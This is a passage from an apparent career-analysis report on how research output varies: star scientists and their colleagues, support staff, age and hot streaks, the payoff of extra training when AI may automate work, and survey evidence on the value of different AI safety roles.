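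*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found no evidence that losing colleagues in their department made the scientists who stayed less productive, even when those colleagues were outstanding. An earlier version of the paper found that the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its doctoral students, and that professors depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked. Professors have usually built up contacts elsewhere, so they rely less than students do on the people nearby.

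Scientists worked in teams less in the 1930s than they do now, so department colleagues may have become more important since then. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) suggests that they have, but only for a few people. The study followed evolutionary biologists at 140 North American universities from 1980 to 2008. During that time, 106 of their departments hired their first star, defined as someone in the top 10% by citations.

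After the star arrived, the rest of the department produced 46% more per scientist. The scientists already there did not become more productive overall. Most of the gain came from scientists hired after the star, whose previous work was 64% better cited than that of earlier recruits. In a later study of Germany, Waldinger found that departments that lost stars declined because they then attracted fewer successful scientists.

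The average for existing staff hides a 96% rise in output among the 9% who had already cited the star's work. Collaboration with the star accounted for much of the increase. However, Agrawal and colleagues gave each author full credit for joint papers, so a paper the star would have written anyway counts as a gain if a colleague joined it. The output of the other existing staff fell by 16%, which could be chance, or could mean that the department moved money and jobs towards the star's topic.

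Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that departments were already improving before they hired a star, which could have explained the later gains. Developmental biologists at the same universities, who would probably have shared in a general increase in funding, had no similar gain. Agrawal and colleagues still advise caution in concluding that the star caused the improvement. Even if the star did, most of the department's gain comes at the expense of other departments, because the better recruits would have worked somewhere else.

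### Competitors and newcomers

Losing a talented colleague can also help a researcher, because it leaves more jobs and funding for everyone else. *Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union to compare these gains with the losses. Of 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 emigrated, and those who left had published about twice as much as those who stayed.

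The people who lost many colleagues might have differed from the rest in other ways. To deal with this, Borjas and Doran predicted each mathematician's losses from the share of their peers who had Jewish surnames. Jewish mathematicians were more than twice as likely to leave, partly because of Soviet antisemitism and partly because Israel offered them citizenship. For those who stayed, the effect depended on whom they had lost:

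| Peers who emigrated | Effect on the output of those who stayed |
|---|---|
| 10% of mathematicians working on the same topics | About 7% more papers |
| 10% of mathematicians at the same institution | No consistent effect |
| 10% of coauthors, for most mathematicians | No clear effect |
| 10% of coauthors, for the 5% with the best coauthors | About 8% fewer papers |

Mathematicians with excellent coauthors also wrote fewer papers on their own or with other people. This agrees with the evidence from stars' sudden deaths that their collaborators lose ideas as well as joint projects.

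By contrast, Borjas and Doran (2012) found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States made Americans who worked on overlapping topics less productive and more likely to move to a worse institution or stop publishing.

These results make sense if each colleague is both a source of ideas and a rival. Coauthors discuss unfinished work and can learn things that never appear in a paper, so losing a very good coauthor hurts them more than the reduced competition helps. People who work on the same topic without collaborating can read a star's papers wherever the star lives, but they compete directly with the star for positions and space in journals. Most department colleagues work on something else, so they learn little from the star and have little to compete over except the department's budget.

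A star can also discourage people from entering a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in these fields, and everyone else published more, than in similar fields whose stars lived. Most of the new work came from outsiders rather than the star's existing rivals, and it was unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who is still alive. Even after the star died, they tended to avoid fields where the star's former colleagues were likely to be hostile to new ideas.

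A field therefore probably loses less than 2.5 coauthors' worth of work through spillovers when a star dies. But newcomers may have done well partly because the star had made the field worth entering, so their success doesn't show that the field would have been better off without the star.

Stars may also affect which kinds of ideas a team pursues. *Two sides of the same coin*, a study of patents, found that teams with a star inventor produced inventions that were less novel but had more influence on later ones. Star inventors may prefer such projects or have more money to develop them, so their presence may not be the cause of the difference.

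### The people whom publication records leave out

Stars also depend on people who rarely appear in these studies. Technicians prepare and run experiments, staff scientists maintain specialist methods over many years, research engineers build software and equipment, and laboratory managers and operations staff handle purchasing, hiring and budgets. Many of them never become authors. Those who do are often in the middle of a long author list, where readers can't tell how much they contributed.

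The samples make the problem worse. Azoulay and colleagues counted only coauthors with faculty posts at medical schools, Oettl counted only those with at least three papers in immunology, and Agrawal and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than three papers. Oettl quotes a typical acknowledgement from 1965, in which an immunologist thanks two doctors for their suggestions and a Mrs Patricia Hubertus for technical assistance. Unless Hubertus also published several papers of her own, none of these methods would detect her contribution.

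The closest evidence comes from Oettl, who sorted acknowledgments by the kind of help their wording described. For each kind, he estimated how much more coauthors' work suffered after a scientist died if that scientist had often been thanked for it.

| Kind of help | Additional change in coauthors' output | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, criticism and advice | −15% | −24% to −6% |
| Materials, such as cells and antibodies | −10% | −19% to 0% |
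| Tests and specialist techniques | −14% | −27% to 0% |
| General technical assistance | −4% | −17% to +11% |

Oettl suggests that advice matters most because it is hard to replace, while many people can provide technical assistance. That is plausible, but the ranges overlap so much that technical assistance could be as valuable as advice. The study also looked at published scientists who sometimes gave technical assistance, not at technicians who gave it every day. A better test would follow a researcher's output after an experienced technician or laboratory manager left, but no large study seems to have done this.

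Research on teams gives another reason to take less prominent members seriously. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, used 24 million papers and 3.9 million American patents to estimate how well cited each person's work tends to be, then tested how those scores predict the success of joint work. The weaker members' scores predicted it better than the stronger members' did. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' scores, which is the number of members divided by the sum of one over each score.

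Suppose one member has a score of 10 and the other has a score of 2. Their ordinary average is 6, but their harmonic average is

2 / (1/10 + 1/2) = 3.3.

Raising the weaker member's score by half, from 2 to 3, increases the team's expected impact by 38%, while the same percentage increase in the stronger member's score, from 10 to 15, adds only 6%.

We would expect this if research often fails at its weakest step, as in Kremer's model of production. But stars may also put less effort into papers with weaker coauthors, or let a student lead a minor project for practice. The weaker member's score would then predict a poor result without causing it. Ahmadpoor and Jones also needed publication records to calculate the scores, so their result applies to support staff only by analogy.

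### What supporting a star is worth

A helper's value depends on how much the other person produces. If σ is 0.85, a researcher at the 99th percentile produces exp(0.85 × 2.33), or about 7.2 times as much as the median researcher. A colleague who raises that output by 15% adds

0.15 × 7.2 = 1.1,

which is slightly more than a median researcher produces independently.

The 15% increase is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. If a researcher has 35 hours a week for research, and output is proportional to those hours, a colleague would have to free up just over five more hours a week to raise output by 15%. The researcher also has to explain tasks and check the results. If this takes 5% of their research time, the gain falls to about 9%.

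If the employer would otherwise have hired someone who raised the researcher's output by 10%, the colleague adds only the remaining 5%.

| Researcher's percentile | Output (median = 1) | Added by a 15% increase | Added after subtracting a replacement's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 90th | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 99th | 7.2 | 1.1 | 0.36 |

An independent research job also has a next-best candidate, so a fair comparison must subtract what the replacement would contribute in each job. Suppose the same person could be a median independent researcher, and the runner-up for that job would produce 0.8 times the median. Taking the job then adds 0.2 times the median researcher's output, compared with 0.36 for supporting the star. But if the other candidate for the support job would have raised the star's output by 13%, supporting the star adds only 0.14, and the independent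 job is better. The better choice can therefore depend on a difference of a few percentage points between two assistants, which is very hard to estimate.

Stars are also easier to recognise in hindsight than in advance. If forecasts have a predictive correlation, r, of 0.4, a researcher forecast to be at the 99th percentile can expect to produce only 2.2 times as much as one forecast to be at the median. Raising the first researcher's output by 15% is then worth about 0.33 times the second's output, before subtracting what a replacement would have added. With an r of 0.8, it is worth about 0.73 times. This favours working for someone with a long and consistent record over someone with one impressive success.

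The star's record may also include much of other people's work. In figures from Li and colleagues that try to remove the effect of collaborators, a scientist at the 99th percentile publishes only 1.9 times as much as the median. Someone who improves the work of the star's whole group still affects all of its output, but someone who only saves the star time may affect much less of it, particularly if the rest of the group works independently.

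A group cannot calculate its total output by adding up what would be lost without each member. If a project needs both a researcher and an engineer and would fail without either, this method credits each of them with the whole project and counts it twice. The calculation is useful to one person who is deciding whether to join, as long as everyone else's choices stay the same.

Operations staff usually help many people a little instead of helping one person a lot, so nobody has to identify a star in advance. With a σ of 0.85, the average researcher produces 1.4 times as much as the median, so a team of 20 produces about as much as 29 median researchers. An operations manager who makes the whole team 5% more productive adds the output of about 1.4 median researchers. If a replacement would have made the team 4% more productive, the manager adds only 1 percentage point, or about 0.29 of a median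 researcher's output.

### Support in AI safety teams

Nobody seems to have measured how much engineers, research managers or operations staff add to the output of AI safety researchers. The studies of life scientists and mathematicians are only a rough guide, because AI research uses different equipment and changes faster.

In experimental AI safety research, an engineer who designs the software for an experiment and notices when a result is wrong is more like a scientific collaborator than someone who gives routine help. Their contribution may be hard to replace, especially if they know the team's code well. Now that AI agents do much of the routine programming, noticing faulty results is probably a larger part of that contribution.

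Someone considering a support job can get better information than these studies provide. They can ask what most often delays the team's research, how long the job has been vacant and what happened when the last person left. If senior researchers have spent six months doing their own hiring and accounts, filling the job could free a lot of research time. If several strong candidates are ready to start next week, the organisation will get most of the benefit whichever of them it hires.

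## At what age and career stage do researchers do their best work?

How much a researcher produces also changes over a career, which matters to anyone deciding whether to start work now or train for longer. Studies of age and achievement measure three things that people often confuse: output per year, the chance that a given paper is the person's best, and the age at which their best work appears. The chance that a given paper is the best can stay the same while output per year rises and falls. The age of best work depends on both, and on when the person started. A scientist who writes most of their papers in their thirties will probably write their best one then, even if a paper they write at 60 is just as likely to be their best.

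### Nobel laureates and inventors

Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, worked out how old 544 Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning research, and added 286 inventors from histories of technology. The combined group made 42% of their great achievements in their thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. Einstein and Dirac both made major contributions at 26, but only 7% of the group had made theirs by that age.

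These figures depend partly on how many scientists there are of each age. Suppose a field has 100 researchers aged 30 and 300 aged 50, and each 30-year-old is twice as likely as each 50-year-old to make a discovery in a given year. The 50-year-olds will still make 60% of the discoveries. Jones corrected for this with American census data. After the correction, the average age at which great innovators became active in research rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, and their peak age rose from about 30 to nearly 40. They didn't become more productive in later life to make up for the late start, so Jones estimates that their potential lifetime output fell by about 30%.

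Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, compared 525 laureates in three fields:

| Field | Mean age, whole period | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 39.9 | 37.6 | 45.0 |

The age at which researchers did their best work changed far more over time than it differed between fields. After 1985, physicists had the highest average age of the three groups, despite their reputation for peaking young, but the recent averages come from few people, so the order is uncertain. Most of the variation in age is between individuals. Changes over time within fields explain about 12% of the variation, and fixed differences between fields explain only 2.5%.

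Founders of successful companies are also older than many people expect. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new American companies were 45 on average when they started them. Founders who had already worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed.

### Longer training and the exception in physics

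Jones thinks the peak moved mainly because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. The age at which laureates finished their highest degree rose by about four years over the century. The world wars provide a further test, because they interrupted some people's training for reasons unrelated to ability. Future laureates who were between their first and final degrees when a war began finished their training about two years later than others. Those delayed by the Second World War also made their great achievements two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on the age of achievement.

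Ordinary inventors show a similar pattern. Their age at first patent has been rising by about six years per century, and they have become less likely to switch between areas of technology. If people train for longer and still end up more specialised, there is probably more to learn.

Jones and Weinberg found that laureates whose prize-winning work was theoretical did it 4.4 years earlier than those whose work was empirical, after adjusting for their age at their highest degree. One explanation is that theorists rely more on abstract reasoning, while experimenters need more accumulated knowledge. Laureates who were a year older at their highest degree did their prize-winning work only 0.3 years later, so a longer education doesn't seem to delay the whole career by the same amount.

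Physics in the 1920s and 1930s was an exception to the general rise in the age at which researchers do their best work. Around 1934, physicists did 78% of their prize-winning work by the age of 40, compared with 19% in 2000. When a new theory makes older knowledge less useful, newcomers have less to catch up on. Werner Heisenberg, for example, nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism, but at 23 he developed an early form of quantum mechanics.

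Machine learning may have gone through something similar. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats the rise of deep learning, which trains large neural networks, as a paradigm shift that began around 2013. In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) also found that the papers computer scientists cite are seven years old on average, compared with about 13 years for mathematicians. This suggests that a newcomer can reach the frontier faster in computer science. But a fast-growing field also has more recent papers to cite, so the age of references doesn't directly measure how much someone needs to learn.

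### Any paper can be the best one

Sinatra and colleagues, who developed the Q-model from their data, also found that most of the physicists they studied wrote their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first publication. But in the order of a physicist's papers, the most-cited one was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. They call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had made him retire.

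To test whether physicists did better work when young, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers and left the publication dates alone. If early papers were better, shuffling would have moved the best ones later. It made no detectable difference, so the early peak in physicists' best work comes from when they publish. They found the same in six other fields.

An invented career of 40 papers shows how this works:

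| Years since first paper | Papers per year | Chance that the best paper appears in this period | Chance that any one paper is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 6–15 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 16–30 | 1 | 37.5% | 2.5% |

This person's best paper is most likely to appear in years 6 to 15, even though their research ability never changes. The rule is also compatible with the rising age of Nobel laureates, because longer training can delay all of a person's papers without changing which one is likely to be the best.

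In Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist's Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* (2016), co-author Dashun Wang calls the research "the hope project" because a scientist's best paper may always be the next one. That is a reasonable encouragement to keep going, but the finding is only about how a person's papers compare with one another. Someone whose papers have rarely had much influence can still write their best one at 60, though it will probably have modest influence compared with other researchers' work. The finding also helps only people who keep doing research.

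### Hot streaks

A researcher's best papers tend to come close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that, among 20,040 scientists, a person's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be if each paper were an independent draw. In a career of 50 papers, that raises the probability from 4% to about 6%.

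Liu and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person has a usual level of impact and a higher one during a hot streak. According to the model, 90% of scientists have at least one streak, and about two-thirds of those have only one. A streak typically lasts about 3.7 years. Scientists don't write more papers during a streak, but the papers they write get more citations. The 90% figure is less certain than the clustering, because a flexible model can fit a streak to ordinary luck.

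Hot streaks fit the random-impact rule because they are equally likely to begin at any point in a person's sequence of papers. The best paper usually falls within the streak, so across many careers it is also equally likely to appear at any point. But after a researcher publishes a very successful paper, their next few are more likely than usual to do well, which gives them some reason to continue with the same work.

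Hot streaks are more likely to begin when a researcher tries many topics and then concentrates on a few. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) measured how widely scientists spread their papers across topics, and found that a streak was 19% more likely to begin at this shift than at a random point. A streak was less likely than usual when scientists explored without then focusing, or focused without having explored. The topic they settled on was less likely than the others they had explored to be their most recent, most cited or most popular.

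The success may have come first, however. A researcher with a promising result has good reason to stay on the topic, and may attract money and collaborators more easily. Scientists did work in larger teams during a streak and smaller ones before it. Even with a 19% increase, the start of a streak is very hard to predict. Trying several topics before specialising is still sensible, since it also helps people learn what suits them.

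### Few careers follow the average

Many studies have found that average output rises quickly early in a career and then slowly declines. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) found the same average pattern among 2,453 computer scientists. Their average output peaked about five years after they were hired, fell slowly for another five and then levelled off.

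Researchers fitted a pair of straight lines to the yearly paper counts of each of 1,091 professors who had been employed for between 10 and 25 years. Only about a fifth had an early rise followed by a slower decline. For two-thirds, two lines didn't fit clearly better than one, so many careers had no obvious turning point. Professors' output most often peaked in their fifth year, but the peak could come in any year. The fifth year is shortly before most universities decide whether to give someone a permanent job, so that deadline may explain the peak better than age does.

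A professor's work also changes during these years. In most of computer science, the first author leads the research and the last author supervises. About 70% of professors were first author on a smaller share of their papers in years four to six than in years one to three. Someone who excels at hands-on research may therefore have only a few years of it before their job becomes mostly management, unless they choose a role that lets them continue.

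Researchers' positions relative to their peers are much more stable than the shape of their careers. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026) reports that very few scientists with low early output later reach the top. This is consistent with the random-impact rule, because a scientist who writes few papers can write their best one late and still produce less than most colleagues throughout their career.

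### Are young researchers more disruptive?

Younger researchers may produce a different kind of work, even if their papers aren't better. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scholars. Younger scientists were more likely to write disruptive papers, which replace established ideas, while older ones were more likely to connect ideas that nobody had linked before. The average age of a scientist's references also rose by about one month for each year of their career.

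The study measured disruption with citations. For each paper, the disruption index is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k),

where i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. The idea is that a truly new paper makes people stop citing what came before. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that if two papers cite only the new paper and one cites both, D is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, a positive score based on only three citing papers.

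Larrègue and Gingras also used the study's own data to rank countries. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with 57.5% and 56% of their papers scoring positive, compared with 26.9% for China, even though researchers in all three countries had been publishing for about five years on average. They conclude that the index measures how people cite, which can vary for many reasons. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-analysed the link with age and also casts doubt on whether the index captures the ability to produce foundational work. These are strong objections. Researchers' citing habits do seem to change with age, but this is weak evidence that they stop having original ideas.

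Even on this measure, the decline isn't the same for everyone. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. They measured how quickly each person entered new fields by fitting

F ∼ N^β,

where F is the number of fields a person has worked in and N is the number of papers they have written. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so doubling his papers went with about 65% more fields. For a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23, doubling went with only 17% more. Scientists in the top quarter by β were about as likely to write highly disruptive papers late in their careers as those in the bottom quarter were at the start. They also published fewer papers each year.

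Youth is also a poor predictor of how disruptive a particular paper will be. In *Beginner's Charm*, a study of more than 29 million articles, Kamal and Baten (2025) found a correlation of only 0.11 between a team's share of first-time authors and how disruptive its paper was. The share of first-time authors therefore explains about 1% of the variation in disruptiveness.

### When is more training worth it?

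Suppose someone can start work now and produce 1 unit of output a year, or train for four years and then produce 3 units a year. If their work will be useful for T years from today, starting now yields T units and training first yields 3(T − 4). Training is better if

3(T − 4) > T, so T > 6.

The useful period therefore has to last more than six years, including the four spent training. More generally, if training takes k years and multiplies yearly output by m, it raises total output when the useful period is longer than k × m/(m − 1) years.

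| Length of training | Output rises 1.5 times | Output doubles | Output triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 4 years | 12 years | 8 years | 6 years |

Doctoral students do research while they train. If they produce half a unit a year, the break-even point in the four-year example falls from six years to five. People who start work now also learn on the job. If they would reach 2 units a year after four years, that alone would raise the break-even point from six years to eight.

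Jones gives a more general version of this trade-off, in which a person should keep training until the benefit of another year, added up over the rest of their career, equals the output they lose by waiting. If ability stays constant with age, someone with 20 useful years left should train for another year only if it would raise their output by more than about 5%. With five years left, it would have to raise their output by more than 25%.

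### How soon AI will do the work

Many people's useful years will end when AI can do the work they trained for, rather than when they retire. Someone who expects 30 useful years would produce 78 units by taking the four years of training and 30 by starting now. Someone who expects five would produce 3 units by training and 5 by starting now. Two people with the same abilities can therefore reasonably make opposite choices if they disagree about how soon AI will be able to do their work.

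Most people are uncertain how long they have, and using only their average estimate would be a mistake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the useful period lasts three years and a 20% chance that it lasts 12. Training and not training are then equally good, even though the average of 4.8 years is below the six-year threshold. Someone who doesn't train produces 4.8 units on average. Someone who trains has a 20% chance of producing 3 × 8 = 24 units, which also averages 4.8. Training does as well on average because it leads to so much more output if AI takes longer than expected.

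This calculation treats every unit of work as equally valuable. If AI arrives in three years, safety research done before then may be especially urgent. If each unit were worth twice as much in that case, starting now would be worth 7.2 on average, while training would still be worth 4.8.

AI can also change how much someone gains from training. If it helps untrained people so much that training multiplies output by only 1.5 instead of 3, the break-even point for four years of training rises from six years to 12. If it instead doubles everyone's output from the fifth year onwards, the break-even point falls to five years, because the years after training become more productive. Four years spent learning to write routine code are therefore a poor use of time if AI already does most of that work, while practice in choosing problems and checking results may stay useful for longer.

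AI may also help people lead research sooner. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports, from an analysis of 41.3 million papers, that scientists who used AI became research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who didn't. More ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference.

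Someone who thinks AI could do their work within a few years can still justify a short period of training. A year of training that raises output by half makes up for the lost time if the useful period, including that year, lasts more than three years. A job that teaches the same skills may do so sooner. A four-year degree is harder for them to justify, unless they can do useful research from the start or leave early if AI advances faster than expected.

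## How much do AI safety roles differ in importance, and how unequal is output within them?

Someone choosing between a job they would do very well and a more important one they would do less well needs to know how much more important the second job is. For AI safety, the evidence consists of a few surveys, sets of interviews and statements by funders, and most of it does not measure how much jobs differ in importance.

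A role's average value is the total value of what the people in it achieve, divided by the number of people. Someone choosing a job needs to know how much value one more person would add, which can be much lower. Suppose a company with no security staff would lose $100 million a year to theft, and ten engineers prevent $95 million of that. The engineers prevent an average of $9.5 million each, but an eleventh might prevent only another $500,000.

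Employers' reports of shortages show how hard it is to find suitable candidates, not how important a role is or how unequal output is within it. A job can be hard to fill because it pays badly or needs an unusual mix of skills.

### What leaders say one more person is worth

80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) seems to be the only survey that puts dollar values on different AI safety paths. Eighteen leaders in the effective altruism movement estimated how much Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, should pay to add to the community one person who could get a particular kind of job.

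| Job the person could get | Median answer | Mean answer | 10th to 90th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety technical research | $2.5 million | $3.3 million | $0.35–8.2 million |
| Senior AI-related security job in the US government | $2.5 million | $11.8 million | $0.45–21.5 million |
| AI strategy research | $1.4 million | $4.0 million | $0.19–10 million |
| China specialist (about to start a policy degree there) | $1.0 million | $2.1 million | $0.07–5.9 million |
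| Policy research on pandemics | $0.95 million | $1.6 million | $0.25–3.8 million |

These answers do concern the value of adding one more person. The median answer for the highest-rated path is only 2.6 times that for the lowest, but answers about any single path varied far more. For AI strategy research, the 90th percentile was 53 times the 10th.

Some of this disagreement may not matter for comparing paths. 80,000 Hours warns that respondents probably had different ideas about what the funder would otherwise do with the money. Someone who thought the money had few other good uses would value every path highly, without changing the ratios between them. But 80,000 Hours didn't publish individual answers, so nobody else can check how much people disagreed about the ratios.

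Medians can also hide large differences. If half the respondents thought research was ten times as valuable as government work and the other half thought the opposite, the two medians would be the same. The government job and technical research have equal medians, but the government job's mean is 3.6 times as high because a few people gave it extremely high values. With only 18 answers, one or two people could account for that gap. The survey is also eight years old, and the field has changed a lot since then.

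The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a 2024 meeting of effective altruism leaders, not all of whom worked on AI safety. On average, they said that leaving a typical junior job unfilled would be as bad for their organisation as losing $272,000, and leaving a senior job unfilled as bad as losing $1.45 million. They valued hiring their first choice instead of their second at about a third of those amounts. Answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions hard to understand.

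The median respondent valued senior hires four to five times as much as junior ones, a larger gap than the one between career paths in 2018. This gap reflects performance as well as the importance of the role, because senior staff usually have both more ability and more responsibility. The comparison is also of little use to someone who can't yet get a senior job.

Leaders in the same survey didn't expect people's backgrounds to make an enormous difference. They estimated the lifetime impact of equally committed recruits from various groups, compared with a typical attendee at an effective altruism conference. The highest median estimate was 3 times the attendee's impact, for both professors at leading universities and doctoral students in the top machine learning programmes.

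They also rated skills from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, and philosophical training averaged 3.0. The ratings rank the skills, but a skill rated 6 isn't necessarily twice as valuable as one rated 3.

### Which jobs are hard to fill?

More recent surveys mostly measure difficulty in hiring. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said they struggled to find potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill in two surveys, one of them its own. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that hiring managers most wanted people who could lead work independently.

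Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes in AI safety, talked to about 30 senior leaders and reported in April 2026 that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. They said other jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the basic requirements. They expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and programmes for other kinds of work to train about 300.

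They claim that generalists, such as programme managers and recruiters, are harder to find than researchers. They say they aren't making a strong claim about whether generalists have more impact, but they do think that additional researchers now add less than before, especially outside the top 10%. They were announcing a new programme for generalists, which gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage.

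Employers may be causing some of the shortage by requiring prior knowledge of AI safety. A commenter who does similar work at a think tank argued that a good programme manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, so organisations may be rejecting excellent people. One of the post's authors replied that managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers often need months to learn enough to make them well.

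A shortage is still some evidence about the value of one more person, because each addition to a group usually matters less as the group grows. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do other work. If the numbers are 3,000 and 300, and the value of each group's work rises with the logarithm of its size at the same rate, one more generalist would add ten times as much as one more researcher. But nobody has measured either group's rate. If one more researcher would add ten times as much as one more generalist when the groups were the same size, the two would be equally valuable at these numbers.

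What employers want can also differ from what the field needs. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 people in the field in early 2024. From these interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues described three kinds of researcher: Connectors develop new ideas and research agendas, Iterators run experiments quickly, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Most organisations wanted Iterators, though those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more. Few wanted Connectors, partly because a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas.

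In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Organisations still wanted Iterators, but most technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments. MATS also thought that someone who sets a new agenda may be worth more to the field than another person working on an existing one. According to the interviews, a shortage of senior researchers is a major obstacle to growth. Each can supervise only a limited number of juniors, so an organisation with money and good applicants may still be unable to hire.

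### What advisers, funders and salaries add

80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* lists more than 20 paths and labels six as key bottlenecks: AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on AI safety), grantmaking, pandemic prevention, American electoral politics, scaling organisations, and technical governance. AI safety technical research is listed but doesn't have that label. The labels reflect the advisers' judgement about where people are most needed, and 80,000 Hours gives no figures for how much more valuable those six paths are.

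Coefficient Giving has argued that the next grantmakers it hires will be exceptionally influential. Dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them to fund. Coefficient Giving also advertised three senior generalist jobs, two of them for chiefs of staff, as "at least as impactful" as its grantmaking jobs. Both claims concern the value of one more person, and the funder sees much of the field, but it made them in material meant to attract applicants.

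Pay is a poor substitute for such estimates, since ranking roles by salary would put research at a rich AI company above policy work at a charity, even if the policy work did more good. Rethink Priorities also notes that although leaders value senior staff four to five times as highly as junior staff, many organisations probably have a smaller gap in pay.

For two AI safety roles that advisers already recommend, a reasonable working assumption is that the more important one is up to three times as important as the other. This is a judgement based mainly on the 2018 medians. The true ratio for a particular pair could easily be ten, but people who know the field disagree so much that a newcomer can rarely be confident which role is more important.

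### How unequal is output within AI safety?

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI safety papers or citations that belongs to the top 1% or 10% of researchers. The closest data are in MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), which tracks papers by the programme's alumni. In the six oldest groups it covers, 53 of 199 alumni had no recorded publication. The group medians ranged from one to three papers, and mean citations ranged from 10 to 46. The means don't show whether one person in each group received most of the citations or many people shared them.

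Publication is also a narrow measure, because some alumni work on private projects at companies and others move into policy. In an earlier survey by MATS, 68% of alumni had published work on alignment, but the most common kind of publication was a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

A MATS staff member, reviewing the summer 2023 programme, thought it plausible that the top one to five participants accounted for most of its impact. If there were 60 participants, five would be the top 8%, and the log spread, σ, would have to be about 1.4 for them to produce just over half the total. With a σ of 0.85, the value for physicists' career citations, they would produce about 30%. The staff member's estimate was a hunch that MATS planned to investigate, so it isn't good evidence for the higher σ.

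MATS has better evidence on how well anyone can predict performance. Mentors rate each fellow's skills, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well applications predicted the combined rating in three groups of 55 to 67 fellows. Applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings, equivalent to correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51.

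These correlations are too high, because MATS tested its predictions on the same people it had used to make them. In the first group, five unrelated pieces of information would explain about 9% of the variance by chance, so the 8% could be noise. A standard correction reduces the other two correlations to about 0.5 and 0.3. But MATS admits few applicants (about 120 of 2,200 in 2026), and predictions usually work less well among people who have already been selected. A predictive correlation, r, of about 0.4 is therefore plausible for AI safety research, although mentors' ratings aren't the same as output.

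Even people who have seen a fellow's work disagree about its quality. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared mentors' ratings with the grades that reviewers gave to fellows' research plans. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive groups. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published. Research plans differ from finished research, but agreement this weak makes it hard to identify the top 10% of fellows, let alone measure how much they produce.

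Estimates of σ for AI safety therefore have to come from other fields, which suggest 0.6 to 0.85 for research and about 0.5 for engineering. Policy and operations lack even comparable estimates from other fields, so the best available substitute is the 0.45 for complex professional jobs in general. AI safety research could be more unequal than physics, because one person has more room to start a whole research topic in a new field, or more equal, because employers select so strictly.

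### When the best result matters most

Total output is a good guide to the value of a person's work when each piece adds about the same amount. In exploratory research, one result may be worth more than all the others combined.

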